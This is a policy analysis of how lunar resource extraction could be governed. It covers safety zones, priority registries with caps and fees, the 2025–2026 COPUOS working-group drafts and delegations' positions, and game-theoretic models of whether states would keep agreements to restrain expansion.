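The Artemis Accords have no registry of priority rights. They rely on safety zones, areas where an operation or an accident could reasonably be expected to cause harmful interference. A signatory tells the others and the UN Secretary-General where its zone is and what it is doing there, and coordinates with anyone who wants to enter. The zone's size should be based on accepted science and engineering, and the zone should end when the operation does. The signatories also commit to respecting free access to all areas of celestial bodies.

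Critics say these zones amount to territorial claims. The state that wants a zone sets its initial boundaries, no international body approves its size, and an operation can last for decades. If other states stay out for that long, the first state gets most of the benefits of owning the ground.

The charge is unfair to the text, which gives no state the right to exclude anyone and mostly adds detail to the duty to consult. The charge is stronger where good sites are scarce. Landing dust travels so far that a radius of two kilometres is easy to justify on safety grounds. A zone of that size covers about 12.6 square kilometres. That is a small part of Shackleton Crater, but on a short ridge it could include every sunlit spot and so shut out all rivals, even if the zone was drawn in good faith.

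The building blocks deal with this somewhat better. Luxembourg and the Netherlands provide that a safety zone must not impede another operator's free access. A state could restrict entry only for a limited period, after giving public notice and reasons, and it would have to consult if zones overlapped. Temporary closures suit blasting or a landing, since the danger passes. They do not determine who may put up solar panels on the best ground, so operators would still need some form of priority right for those sites.

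National regulators cannot fill the gap either. Larsen (2021), in *Is There a Legal Path to Commercial Mining on the Moon?*, notes that the US aviation regulator licenses launches but has no authority to order a Chinese operator away from an American company's mine. Li, in *Unifying Outer Space*, proposes a single lunar mining authority under the UN to license operations and keep them from interfering with one another. That would settle who decides, but it would require much more trust from states than a shared map does.

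### Sharing information first

Current efforts concentrate on mapping objects and activities on the Moon. The Open Lunar Foundation, an American nonprofit, is developing the Lunar Ledger, a proposed international platform for this information. Since 2022, the foundation has held over 200 structured conversations with governments, space agencies, companies, insurers and scientists, according to Open Lunar Foundation's *Lunar Ledger* (2026). It submitted a summary of their views and a list of the fields an entry would contain to the 2026 session of the COPUOS Legal Subcommittee.

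Other papers at the 2026 session addressed the same subject. Open Lunar Foundation's *Lunar Policy Platform UNCOPUOS* (2026) reports that the Lunar Policy Platform set out practical ways to share lunar information and called the Ledger "a promising effort in this direction". The endorsement is not fully independent, because the foundation had paid for consultations by the platform the year before. The International Institute of Space Law submitted a legal analysis of Article XI by a group of volunteer experts from several continents. According to IISL (2026), the group worked under significant time constraints, and its adviser chairs a COPUOS working group.

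Conversations do not commit anyone to publish their plans, and a voluntary ledger will probably miss the plans that matter most. A company has little reason to hide a lander that is about to touch down, since it wants others to keep clear. But it may well not disclose a deposit it has just found, because competitors could learn the location from the notice and the company would get no protection in return. Companies could therefore disclose more if registering gave them some form of priority than they would under a notice registry, provided that speculators do not fill the register with false plans.

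### Two companies on a sunlit ridge

A hypothetical ridge near the lunar south pole is four kilometres long and has ten small sites that are sunlit for most of the year. A plant mining ice in the dark crater below needs electricity, so whoever controls the ridge largely controls the ice. For this reason, the Hague group's definition of space resources includes solar energy, but only when collected at "unique and scarce locations".

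On the day the registry opens, Company B, which has no lander, files for all ten sites. A week later Company A, which is building a lander, files for two of them. If priority depended only on the filing date, A would have to negotiate with B for any site on the ridge.

Now suppose the registry lets each filer hold no more than two sites, or 20% of the ridge. As on the seabed, a filer must name two sites of similar value for each one it wants, and the registry reserves one of each pair for latecomers. B names four sites and gets two. A names four of the other six and also gets two. That leaves four reserved sites and two open ones.

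Each company pays $1 million for a site in the first year. The fee doubles every year until equipment is working there, then returns to $1 million. Each claim lasts ten years. Company A finishes its installation at the end of the third year, while Company B signs a launch contract but builds nothing.

| Year | Fee for an idle site | Deadline at the end of the year | A pays for two sites | B pays for two sites |
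|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | None | $2 million | $2 million |
| 2 | $2 million | Signed launch contract | $4 million | $4 million |
| 3 | $4 million | None | $8 million | $8 million |
| 4 | $8 million | Equipment working on site | $2 million | $16 million, then loses both sites |
| 5–10 | $16 million, still doubling | Half the planned power by year 6, expiry in year 10 | $2 million a year | Nothing |
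| Total | | | $28 million | $30 million |

B pays slightly more to hold two idle sites for four years than A pays to use two sites for ten. The fee would discourage a small speculator, but $30 million is trivial for a government that wants to keep a rival off the ridge, so the four-year deadline and the cap would have to stop it. Extensions should be rare, perhaps a single year after a launch failure, or the deadline will stretch as deadlines did on the seabed.

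When B loses its sites, the cap stops A from taking them, so they may stand empty if nobody else can reach the Moon. The registry could let A use them on one-year terms until another filer is ready. It must also limit safety zones, because a zone with a two-kilometre radius at the middle of the ridge would cover all ten sites. No zone should extend over another registered site without the consent of that site's operator. The companies could share a landing pad some distance away, behind a bank of regolith to catch the dust.

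A's right could expire without freeing the site, because under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, equipment on the Moon still belongs to its owner and the state that registered it keeps jurisdiction over it. If A's right ended in year ten and its solar towers were still there, the next user could not lawfully move them. A should therefore post a bond when it files and get the money back only after it has cleared the site or sold the equipment to its successor. A could renew if nobody is waiting for the site, but should otherwise have to leave, since a right that always renewed would be hard to reconcile with Article II.

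### Filing for thousands of sites at once

A registry could easily manage ten sites and two companies, but in a few days an AI system could go through every orbital image of the Moon, rank tens of thousands of locations, and write a plausible work plan for each. Mass filing is already possible without AI, as satellite filings show. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Paper calls for satellite ceiling linked to brightness* reports that companies have proposed more than 1.7 million satellites in filings with the US communications regulator, about a million of them from SpaceX. But when the fee is low, the work still needed to prepare a filing is the only limit on how many are made, and AI would remove most of it.

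First come, first served would then be a poor rule, because the best sites would go to whoever had the fastest software on opening day. The registry could treat all filings within, say, 90 days as simultaneous and draw lots where they overlap. It would need to limit each filer to one ticket per site, however many applications the filer sent.

Staff could not keep up either. If each filing took an examiner one day, 5,000 filings would keep twenty examiners busy for a year. Under Sundahl's procedure, each filing would also go to every nearby operator, and any objection would start consultations. A company could therefore use AI to object to everything its rivals proposed. AI could help the registry find overlaps and copied work plans, but limiting how many filings an applicant may have pending would be simpler, and would work even if applicants had better software than the registry.

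A flat fee for each site would help, but a rich company could still afford to claim many sites. At $1 million each, a thousand sites would cost $1 billion in the first year. The fee could instead rise with the number of sites held, so that the first costs $1 million a year, the second $2 million and the thousandth $1 billion. Two sites would then cost $3 million a year, and a thousand would cost about $500 billion.

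Such a fee works only if the registry records who owns each applicant. Five hundred shell companies with two sites each would pay $1.5 billion a year for the same thousand sites. The limits should therefore apply jointly to all applicants under common control, and to each state that authorises operators, because a firm could otherwise register subsidiaries under several flags of convenience. The seabed regime has similar rules against monopolies. In 2013 the council of the International Seabed Authority asked its legal and technical commission to review them for all three types of mineral deposit.

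Work deadlines become less useful as machines get cheaper. If a small rover counts as working equipment, a company could hold a thousand claims by placing a rover on each, much as one satellite used to secure the rights for a constellation of thousands. The registry could require output in proportion to the claim, such as half the power that a site can supply. This would prevent companies from holding claims with token rovers, but it would not stop an operator that can build everywhere. A company that doubled its number of plants every year might meet every deadline.

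Deadlines and idle fees would even favour such a company, because they take sites from slow operators and offer them to whoever can build next. So during an industrial explosion, the cap and the reserved sites would have to protect latecomers. The number of reserved sites would grow with the number of claims, since a filer that won a thousand sites would have had to survey and give up another thousand of similar value. The member states would need to set the cap before the registry opened, while none of them knew whose company would reach the cap first.

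## Which of these would states accept today?

As of December 2026, the main space powers and most developing countries could probably accept a registry that gives notice of work sites and a duty to review the rules regularly. They would probably reject a moratorium or a limit on quantity. A cap on how many sites one company may hold also looks unlikely, because it needs the consent of governments whose companies might reach it. The best evidence of what states would accept comes from the UN's space committee, COPUOS, whose 110 members decide by consensus and hope to finish a set of non-binding principles in 2027. Smaller groups of governments could go further by making deals among themselves or adding conditions to the licences they issue.

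### A five-year plan for principles

Belgium got space resources onto the agenda of the COPUOS Legal Subcommittee in 2017, but the subcommittee took another four years to create a working group. Riordan, Machoň and Kozák Csajková (2026), in *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities*, write that some delegations thought existing law was sufficient and feared that a legal working group would hold back innovation.

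The group's mandate, published by UNOOSA, is to collect information, study existing law, assess whether a further framework would help, draft "initial recommended principles" and suggest next steps. Those steps may include rules and benefit-sharing, so governments have left room for something stronger later. The principles will not be binding, but if COPUOS agrees on them, the UN General Assembly may adopt them in a resolution.

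The five-year plan runs from 2023 to 2027 and scheduled a draft for 2026, but the group's vice-chair had one ready about a year early. According to a United Nations note, members received this first draft on 14 March 2025, and revised versions followed in July, October and December.

The text has been hard to finish, even though work on it started early. In April 2026 the group held eight meetings during the subcommittee's session, plus two just before it and one just after, according to its report to the United Nations. Members went through the preamble, the definitions and the principles in order. During the session, Austria complained that the draft still had many brackets and options, and urged the chairs to be bold in updating it.

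Steven Freeland, the Australian law professor who chairs the group, produced a consolidated draft that September. Ünüvar describes it as a text in which earlier alternatives have been "selected, combined or removed". Members can still reopen any of it, so a government whose bracketed wording was deleted may not have given up on it. The group held the first of six planned meetings on 24 September and has until the subcommittee's session in April 2027 to hold the other five.

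### Agreed subjects, disputed wording

The July 2025 draft by Freeland and Ahmed shows where members were closest. Its first part covers subjects on which members had a common understanding "in general terms", which is looser than agreement on wording. Under this part, states would comply with the Outer Space Treaty, keep all areas of celestial bodies open to others, use them peacefully, avoid harmful contamination, share information and supervise their companies.

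Some of the provisions would matter a great deal if states followed them. States would have to give due regard to countries that cannot yet extract anything but may want to later, which is a basis for reserving sites for them. They would also have to restore the areas they worked to their original condition "to the greatest extent practicable". Operators cannot put back ice that a crew has consumed, so they and their critics could interpret that duty very differently.

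Members disagreed even on whether the principles should use "shall" or "should". The draft puts disputed text in brackets, including a proposed line in the preamble confirming that the text creates no binding rights or obligations, a requirement for environmental impact assessments before a state authorises a company, and a phrase limiting the duty to share information to what is "feasible and practicable". The exclusion of orbits, radio spectrum and solar energy from the definition of space resources is also in brackets.

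The hardest question is still whether extraction counts as appropriation. In the July draft, states promised only to avoid national appropriation, which leaves both readings of Article II open. Members provisionally added clearer language that September, according to Space Renaissance International's *SRI Input to SRWG October 2025* (2025), a submission from an observer group that wants the principles to confirm that extraction is lawful. By April 2026 China had submitted its own wording on how to balance freedom of use with non-appropriation, so the question was still unsettled.

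Under a draft principle proposed by one member, states would monitor their own operators and "consider establishing a special international body" to ensure that operators follow international law. The draft doesn't identify the member or give the body any powers, staff or money. The promise is weak, and the group had yet to discuss this addition in detail.

### What governments asked for in April 2026

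An automatic transcript from the United Nations records what 27 delegations said about space resources during one morning of the April 2026 session. The United States wanted a short set of high-level, non-binding principles and treated the Artemis Accords as a starting point. It argued that the core space treaties are enough to protect states' interests during the first missions. It called it "counterproductive" to discuss how to share the benefits of resources that nobody has extracted on a large scale. It also plans to draw on early demonstration missions in its contributions to the group, so it may not support detailed rules until American companies have started work.

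Russia asked for strict rules that apply worldwide and for mechanisms to monitor operators. It objected to the safety zones in the Accords and to national laws that recognise title to extracted minerals, and warned that such laws could make later international agreement difficult or even impossible. The warning resembles the general case for bargaining early, and Russia's latest lunar lander crashed in 2023. But Russia also wants to agree on definitions first, and to count orbits, radio frequencies and radiation as space resources. That would bring in subjects that the ITU already handles and probably lengthen the talks.

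China was more positive about the draft. It supported benefit-sharing and suggested exploring an "operational registration system" to keep activities orderly, but did not say whether the system would only record operations or also approve them. It also wanted the principles to address practical problems and take account of countries' future plans.

European governments differed mainly over how much detail to include. The Netherlands wanted further work on priority rights, comprehensive registration, liability and dispute settlement. It suggested regulating exploration first and leaving more rules on exploitation until the industry develops. Germany asked for principles that go beyond restating existing law and for special procedures to protect scientific sites. Italy was wary of burdensome, untested requirements. Britain wanted the wording to make clear that the principles are non-binding,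 and was not ready to support environmental impact assessments without more detail. France hoped to finish a basic set of principles by 2027, starting with subjects on which states already agree, such as scientific research.

India spoke for the Group of 77 and China, which represents more than 130 developing countries. The group was concerned about national laws that allow mining, and insisted that developing countries must not be excluded from the benefits. It thought an international instrument on commercial activities could be useful. Iran went further and called for an eventual binding framework. Brazil said its new space law allows for resource activities, but that it would not write detailed rules until there was a broad international understanding.

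These positions leave some room for agreement on notice and consultation, but much less on sharing benefits. Most developing countries consider a discussion of benefit sharing essential, and the United States does not want to start one.

### The submissions of 2022 and 2023

Riordan and colleagues studied an earlier stage of the same talks. They collected the papers and recordings that governments and observer organisations gave the working group in 2022 and 2023, and coded the two sets separately. They then sorted the main themes into four scenarios from earlier research, which differ in how widely people share access to space resources and how much they prioritise sustainability on Earth.

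| Scenario | What happens in it | Submissions linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| Space cartel | Large companies backed by leading states take sites first come, first served, under voluntary rules | Russia, Belarus and China, which warned against this |
| Open space | Many public and private actors coordinate through markets and adaptive rules | Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Belgium and other Western states |
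| Earth-space sustainability | Countries share resources fairly and protect the environment on Earth and in space | Some European states and New Zealand, on a few points |
| Earth-centric gold rush | Large companies use space resources to ease environmental damage on Earth, under deals among a few states | Belgium, which warned about unilateral and club-based rules |

The table's categories mix what governments hoped for with what they feared. Russia and China appear under "space cartel" because they wanted to prevent one, while Western states appear under "open space" because they liked the idea. The table is therefore a better guide to what worried governments than to the rules they would sign.

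Riordan and colleagues found no submission from a country or observer that demanded a moratorium on mining, even where fears about exhausting resources were strongest. States asked for fair sharing of benefits instead. These submissions predate the first draft, and governments may not bother to propose something they expect to fail, so the lack of demands does not prove that they would all refuse a moratorium. But none of the 27 delegations in the April 2026 debate asked for one either.

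### Two lunar groups with overlapping members

The first eight countries signed the Artemis Accords in October 2020. Albania, Croatia, Côte d'Ivoire and San Marino were among those that joined in 2026, according to Dooren, and Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October, according to NASA (2026). Signatories affirm that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation, and they intend to use what they learn to help develop international rules, including at COPUOS.

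The rival group has formed around the International Lunar Research Station, the base that China and Russia plan to build. In April 2025 Chinese officials counted 17 countries and international organisations as participants, including Pakistan, South Africa, Egypt and Belarus. The participants have agreed to cooperate on a construction and research project, which is a different kind of commitment from signing a list of principles.

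The two groups are not sharply divided. Thailand and Senegal have joined both. India has signed the Accords but also read out the developing countries' complaint about national mining laws. Brazil, Colombia, Chile and Argentina are also signatories, and in April all four raised concerns about benefit-sharing, unequal access or de facto appropriation. The United States therefore cannot count on 77 votes for its interpretation of the rules, nor are the other states a united bloc led by China.

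American policy has meanwhile put more emphasis on speed. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose a way of authorising new kinds of space activity that existing regulations do not clearly cover. An order that December set goals to return Americans to the Moon by 2028 and establish the first parts of a permanent outpost by 2030. Neither order rules out a notice system, but an administration with those deadlines is unlikely to accept a pause.

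The two countries' allies also describe space differently. Germany told the subcommittee that the Outer Space Treaty makes space a global commons. The United States rejected that description in a 2020 order, which is still the clearest American statement on the point.

### Deadlock in the parent committee

Even if the working group agrees on principles, they still have to pass through COPUOS. Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*, reports that the committee's June session ended without an agreed report, and so without an agreed agenda for 2027. One dispute was over the term "developing countries". The United States had rejected it in February in favour of "countries in special situations", while China and several others wanted to keep it. "Developing countries" also appears in some of the proposed principles on space resources.

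Italy, which chairs the committee, was asked to seek agreement at the General Assembly in October on the 2027 agenda. The UN is also short of cash because some members have paid late or not at all, so it cut the June session from eight days to seven.

Six more states joined COPUOS in 2026, which makes consensus harder to reach. If each of the 110 members independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, all of them would accept it only about one time in three. In practice many members follow the lead of a larger group, so an uncontroversial text has a better chance than that. Whether a strong text is accepted depends mostly on a few governments.

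A UN space conference could give the principles more political attention. UNOOSA's *UNISPACE IV negotiating document* proposed holding one from 12 to 23 July 2027, open to all UN members, with space resources among its subjects. That year is the sixtieth anniversary of the Outer Space Treaty. Many states support the idea and Austria has offered a large contribution, but a funding shortfall remains. In June, Italy told the committee that members needed more time to reach consensus, according to the United Nations (2026). A conference would involve more senior officials, but it would not remove the American objection to benefit-sharing or the Russian objection to national laws.

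### How acceptable is each instrument?

The ratings below are judgements about whether the United States, China, Russia and the main group of developing countries could all accept an instrument within the next few years. Each instrument has a mild and a strong version, and the difference between them often matters more than the choice of instrument.

| Instrument | Mild version | Acceptability | Strong version | Acceptability |
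|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of claims | Advance notice of work sites | Fairly high | Priority rights with a cap on each holder | Low |
| Sunset and adaptive clauses | Reviews at set times or after set growth | Fairly high | Limits that start automatically at a threshold | Low |
| Framework convention | Definitions, reporting and regular meetings | Low to medium | A protocol limiting quantity | Very low |
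| Provisional application | Notification duties from signature | Low, until there is a treaty text | A quantity limit from signature | Very low |
| Interim moratorium | A pause above the needs of the first bases | Low | A ban on all extraction except for science | Very low |

**Registry.** A notice registry has supporters on every side. China itself raised the idea of registration, the Netherlands wants the registry to be comprehensive, and South Africa asked for prior notification. Signatories of the Accords already promise to share information about their sites. The main obstacle is money. The Maldives pointed out in April that a planned repository for information under Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty still had no budget, and Martinez reports that UNOOSA struggles even to keep its existing register of space objects up to date. A voluntary register outside the UN would be cheaper, but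 China and Russia might not trust it.

Priority rights would revive the argument over appropriation. Russia objects to any special legal regime for areas that someone is developing, and Chile worries that zones around sites could exclude others in practice. A cap on how much each holder could have would address Colombia's concern that the most capable operators could end up with everything. But it would make the system less attractive to the United States, whose companies might be the first to reach the cap.

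**Review clauses.** Britain called a review mechanism essential, and Germany, the Netherlands and Malaysia all favoured rules that develop with the industry. A regular review is easy to accept because each side can hope that later evidence will support its view. The version in the current talks is weaker than the one in the table, since the July 2025 draft only allowed states to review the principles. An automatic limit is much harder to accept, because governments would have to agree to its consequences now. The United States would probably see it as another attempt to settle terms before there is anything to regulate.

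**Framework convention.** Brazil and Argentina consider existing law insufficient, and the Group of 77 is open to a new instrument. The United States thinks existing treaties are enough for now, and Britain wants even the principles to include a statement that they create no obligations. Both might eventually accept a convention limited to reporting and meetings, especially if the first missions cause disputes.

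The Maldives recommended the 2023 agreement on marine life in the high seas as a precedent, because it added to existing law without replacing it and gave a say to states that do not operate there. The agreement entered into force in January 2026. But it followed nearly twenty years of discussion among governments, the United States has signed without ratifying, and Russia dissociated itself from the text. A space treaty that the United States and Russia did not join would lack two of the states it most needs.

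States have accepted **provisional application** before, but it requires a treaty, and no delegation in the April debate proposed even a short one on notification. If such a treaty existed, states would find it fairly easy to accept provisional application of duties that resemble those in Article XI. Provisional application would not make a quantity limit more attractive, because a government that dislikes a limit will not want it to take effect sooner.

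**Moratorium.** A total ban would disrupt American and Chinese plans for their bases, and even a pause above a threshold would limit whichever country expected to grow fastest. Brazil's decision to hold off on detailed rules is the closest thing to restraint in the current talks, but it applies only to Brazil, which gives up little by waiting, and doesn't ask other countries to stop.

### Agreements without a global treaty

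The United States and China could settle their most urgent problem between themselves. Each wants to keep the other's machines at a safe distance but fears that the other will claim too much ground. In 2025, NASA's acting head warned in a directive on lunar reactors that the first country to install one could declare a keep-out zone. China has the same reason to worry about an American reactor. They could therefore agree on a maximum size for safety zones, advance notice of landings, and leaving part of each sunlit ridge open.

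One Cold War precedent is the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to prevent incidents between their warships at sea, which they signed without settling their larger disputes. China and the United States have also had some practical contact about their spacecraft. They exchanged data on their Mars orbiters in 2021, and in 2025 China's space agency warned NASA of a possible collision between satellites and offered to move its own.

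American law makes a bilateral deal with China harder, because since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with the country without special approval. The State Department could negotiate instead, though NASA would have to carry out much of the agreement. A bilateral deal on zones seems much more likely than one on quantity. Russia and Iran would object to anything that bypassed COPUOS, but they could do little to stop it.

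A larger group of states could build on the Artemis Accords. In 1984, eight industrial states agreed not to license their companies to mine seabed areas that another member had already assigned. They applied this agreement alongside their national laws, without waiting for the Law of the Sea Convention. Signatories of the Accords could do the same for lunar sites, and add a cap on each operator before any member has much to lose.

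Such a club would not bind China. If the partners in the Chinese-Russian station started their own register, the same ridge could appear in both registers. The two groups would then need to recognise each other's entries, which might be easier than merging their rules. Belgium's warning about clubs is reasonable, because countries outside both groups would have no say in the terms. Open membership would help those countries only if they could still get useful sites after joining late.

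Governments could also act through the licences they issue. Canada suggested in April that the working group could next work on guidance for national laws, and Colombia asked for similar help. Open Lunar Foundation's *Inside COPUOS* describes how COPUOS principles usually become guidelines and best practices, which then shape national rules. That takes time, but several countries are writing their rules now. Saudi Arabia has prepared draft regulations on space resources for public comment, and the American authorisation process is also open to change.

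A licence could include four conditions:

- The company must publish its site and its output.
- The licence expires after a set tonnage, unless the government renews it.
- Any later international limit applies to the company without compensation.
- The government will not license a site that another country has already registered, if that country does the same in return.

The third condition would be much easier to impose before a company builds a plant than after. It would also weaken any claim that a later limit had unfairly changed the terms of the investment. Since companies can move to another country, this route works best if the main licensing states act together. The United States matters most because of its launch industry and NASA's role as a customer, and its current policy is to make authorisation easier.

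### What would change officials' minds?

MacAskill suspects that officials ignore large-scale rules because they consider very rapid expansion into space extremely unlikely. The April statements are consistent with this. Britain wanted to postpone guidelines on bringing resources back to Earth for sale until that becomes economically viable, and the United States did not want to discuss sharing benefits before large-scale extraction begins. Both positions are sensible if the industry grows slowly enough for governments to respond later.

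They could also reflect self-interest, since a government with a good chance of leading may not want to limit itself. Better evidence of fast growth should make officials more willing to negotiate if they are mainly sceptical of it, but could make them less willing if they are protecting a lead, because it would raise the value of what they might win. Doubt and self-interest probably both play some part. Doubt better explains why countries with no prospect of mining mostly ask for a share of the benefits, even though they have good reason to want limits on others.

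The first evidence would probably come from factories on Earth. World electricity generation has recently grown by roughly 3% or 4% a year, and doubling it in four years, as Binder expects early in an industrial explosion, would require growth of 19% a year. Finance ministries would notice such growth long before anyone built a large plant on the Moon. A machine that made most of its own spare parts from lunar soil would be more direct evidence, as would a dispute over a landing site, which could change the debate as the Exxon Valdez spill changed the one about Antarctica.

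Most of these signs would come late, and some would show who was ahead. Forecasts could come earlier. The working group is already supposed to consult scientific and technical experts, so it could ask them what lunar extraction would look like if output doubled every twenty years, every five years or every year. Delegates could then see which of their rules would fail in the fastest case, even if they didn't believe it would happen.

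MacAskill's "if-then" approach could also help with benefit-sharing. A duty to share that started only above a high threshold would require nothing of the United States during its first missions and would give developing countries a promise they do not have now. But once American officials expect growth to pass that threshold soon, with their own country in the lead, they may refuse to accept the duty.

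## Could the instruments work together against a state or company that is moving fast?

None of the five instruments alone could hold back a fast-moving state or company, but governments could adopt several in sequence, beginning with steps that need no treaty. The sequence could work if extraction took decades to become large. If it took ten years, there would be little time to spare, and if it took two, most of the steps would come too late unless governments had prepared them in advance. The sequence also requires that each side can respond when the other breaks its commitments, which becomes impossible once one side has a lead that nobody can reverse.

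### From pledges to protocols

Governments could start with matching pledges. The United States could pledge to stop its operators from processing more than 100,000 tonnes of lunar soil a year as long as China does the same, and China could make the same pledge in return. This moratorium above a threshold could begin within months. In a comment on *Space governance problem profile*, an aerospace engineer argues that US policy is probably easier to act on than broad international agreements, which is a reason to start with a US pledge. But each government would count tonnes in its own way, and either could withdraw without notice.

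A notice registry would give both sides the same figures, though it would not stop anyone from digging. Each state would report its sites, machines and output, and others could compare the reports with photographs from orbit.

A short framework treaty would make reporting a legal duty, open plants to inspectors and create a conference that could adopt limits. If the treaty applied provisionally, these duties would bind states as soon as they signed it. MacAskill suggests a clause that could go into any new space law or treaty and would make travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of resources there, conditional on international agreement. According to Forethought, he thinks the clause would meet little resistance.

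Protocols would then add binding limits on quantity, which would start when registered output crossed a threshold. No earlier step provides these.

Losing the registry would do the most damage. Without agreed figures, nobody could show that output had reached a trigger, and accusations of broken pledges would be hard to settle. National satellites could provide only some of the missing information. If the pledges failed, the other steps could continue, but companies might build large plants during the talks and then lobby to protect them.

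If the treaty failed, states might keep up the pledges and the registry out of habit, but nothing would bind a government that changed its mind. An essay in The Space Review predicts this kind of failure because America's rivals would never consent to a shared framework that respects human freedom, and it praises the non-binding Artemis Accords for that reason. This seems too pessimistic about reporting duties, since China has suggested exploring a registration system, but the essay may be right about limits.

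If the protocols alone failed, the parties would have an accurate record of the race but no way to slow it down. They could guard against this by putting a standstill in the treaty itself, so that once output reached the trigger, no operator could add machines until a protocol was in force.

Negotiating could also make the race worse. *The Political Economy of Subsidizing Space Commerce* (Francois and Polanco, 2026) uses an economic model to explain why governments subsidise research that could help their companies seize resources by force, even though governments are liable for the damage. Its explanation is that a state with more dangerous companies can push for a more favourable treaty. Pledges made before the talks would help only if they covered the capability to use force as well as tonnage.

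### Three speeds

Suppose operators process 1,000 tonnes of soil in the year talks begin, and output then grows steadily to a million tonnes a year, the level at which the limits start. The table shows how much they would be processing by the time each step was ready. The times for pledges and the registry are guesses. The treaty's time comes from the 1994 seabed agreement, which took four years to negotiate and nearly four more months to apply provisionally. The protocol's time is the treaty's time plus the 45 months between the adoption of the ozone convention and the start of the Montreal Protocol.

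| Step | Time from start of talks | Output if growth takes 40 years | Output if growth takes 10 years | Output if growth takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pledges | 6 months | 1,100 tonnes | 1,400 tonnes | 5,600 tonnes |
| Notice registry | 18 months | 1,300 tonnes | 2,800 tonnes | 180,000 tonnes |
| Framework treaty, applied provisionally | 4.3 years | 2,100 tonnes | 20,000 tonnes | Past the threshold |
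| Quantity protocol | 8 years | 4,000 tonnes | 250,000 tonnes | Past the threshold |

Over 40 years, output would double about every four years, and every step could be ready long before it was needed. The larger danger would be neglect, because pledges made by one president would have to last through perhaps nine more elections, and a registry with little to record could easily lose its funding.

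Over ten years, output would double about once a year, the fastest rate that Binder estimates for a machine economy on Earth. The protocol would take effect two years before output reached the threshold. If the talks ran three years late, as the Intelsat talks did, it would take effect a year after. The treaty would already be in place, so a standstill clause could hold output steady until the protocol took effect.

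If the growth took two years, output would double about every ten weeks. An adjustment under Montreal-style rules takes about fourteen months from proposal to effect, and output would grow more than fiftyfold in that time. This case is much less likely than the other two, based on estimates of how fast industry could grow. But Forethought argues that AI able to replace human researchers could compress decades of technological development into years or months. Extraction could also grow faster than machines in space can copy themselves if a booming industry on Earth sent finished machines into space.

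In the two-year case, the timing of the first talks matters most. If governments waited for advanced AI, they would probably have time for pledges and a basic registry. If they began talks in early 2027 and advanced AI arrived in 2030, with large-scale extraction two years later, a treaty could apply provisionally by the middle of 2031. The protocol would still come about three years too late, so governments would have to rely on the standstill clause. The United States and China would have to agree to that clause before knowing which of them would be ahead.

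### A game of restraint

A simple game shows when two states would keep such an agreement. Each year, each state either restrains or expands its extraction. The numbers are illustrative payoffs for that year.

| | State B restrains | State B expands |
|---|---|---|
| **State A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **State A expands** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

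This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. If the states play only once, each does better by expanding, whatever the other does. Both therefore expand and get 1, although both would have got 3 if neither had expanded.

Restraint can be stable if the states face the same choice every year. Suppose each state restrains itself until the other expands, then expands every year after that. Let *d* be the value a state puts on a payoff next year, as a fraction of its value now. Continued restraint is worth 3 every year, or 3/(1 − *d*) in total. A breach is worth 5 now and 1 in every later year, or 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*) in total. Restraint is worth at least as much as a breach if *d* is 0.5 or more, so even a rather impatient government would keep the agreement.

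Slow detection makes cheating more attractive. If the rival takes *k* years to notice and respond, the cheater collects 5 in each of those years, and restraint is stable only if *d* to the power *k* is at least 0.5. The agreement survives a six-year delay if *d* is 0.9, but fails with a two-year delay if *d* is 0.7.

The agreement breaks down when retaliation no longer works. Growth alone would not break it, because if every payoff doubled each year, the cheat would gain more from a breach but also lose more from the rival's later retaliation. Suppose a breach has a probability *q* of giving the cheat a lead that the rival can never reverse, so that the cheat gets 5 every year and the rival gets nothing. Restraint is then stable only if *d*(1 − *q*) is at least 0.5. A state with *d* at 0.9 would keep its word as long as *q* was below about 44%. If *q* were above 50%, even the most patient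 state would break the agreement.

The rival can do the same calculation. If it expects a breach to leave it with nothing permanently, it has a reason to move first, even if it would have preferred mutual restraint. *Apparent strength conceals instability* (2013) describes a similar situation in a mathematical model of how historical states collapse. In one version, a passive player always ends up with less power than an aggressive one, while two passive players share leadership over time. The players are factions within a state, so the comparison is loose.

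The agreement could last longer if the weaker side kept some means of retaliation that the stronger side's growth did not erode. *Tom Davidson's Shortform* considers a deal in which other countries supply the United States with advanced chips in return for access to its best AI. The United States might drop the deal once it had superintelligence and no longer needed them. Davidson's solution, which he credits to the AI Futures Project, is a kill switch that would let those countries destroy American data centres if that happened.

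A milder version for space would keep the leader's plants dependent on chips from several countries, any of which could stop deliveries. The leader would have a strong reason to make its own chips, so inspectors would have to watch for new chip factories as well as excavators. A right to destroy plants would be riskier, since a false alarm could start a war.

### Why visible industry helps

MacAskill is fairly hopeful that rivals could restrain their industries. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* treats some agreements of this kind as repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The United States could pledge to limit how much new power generation it builds each year and keep to that limit, and China could respond by doing the same. MacAskill expects the leaders of both countries to prefer slower growth to extremely fast growth, because an economy that doubles every six months would threaten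 their hold on power.

The game supports this argument as long as each side would soon notice a breach. MacAskill thinks spying and hacking would make it very hard to hide faster development for long. Power stations also take time to build, so a rival could respond before the new ones had produced much. But he sees a strong temptation to break an agreement on AI itself, because progress could be so fast that one side might overtake the other before the breach was discovered.

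Extraction on the Moon is more like power generation than software, because a company must launch heavy equipment, land it and move a great deal of soil, and other countries can watch each stage. A limit on factories and power stations on Earth would also slow expansion into space, because the first machines have to come from Earth.

### Does the first mover stay ahead?

Jordan Stone, who works on space governance, argues that whoever moves first in space could gain lasting control. Stone divides the competition for humanity's long-term future into three stages: the Earth, the solar system and other stars. If no one dominates the Earth after superintelligence arrives, someone might still dominate the solar system by building a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors around the Sun. The collectors would be made of material from asteroids or planets.

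On this view, even a country far behind on Earth could overtake the leader. Stone thinks it might succeed if it already had mines and factories in space, invested far more than others were willing to, or built up quietly until it was too late to stop. Rivals might also be too busy with their own survival to respond. Early mining would therefore matter well before anyone built a swarm, because whoever had access to the lunar poles, asteroids and propellant depots could use new technology first.

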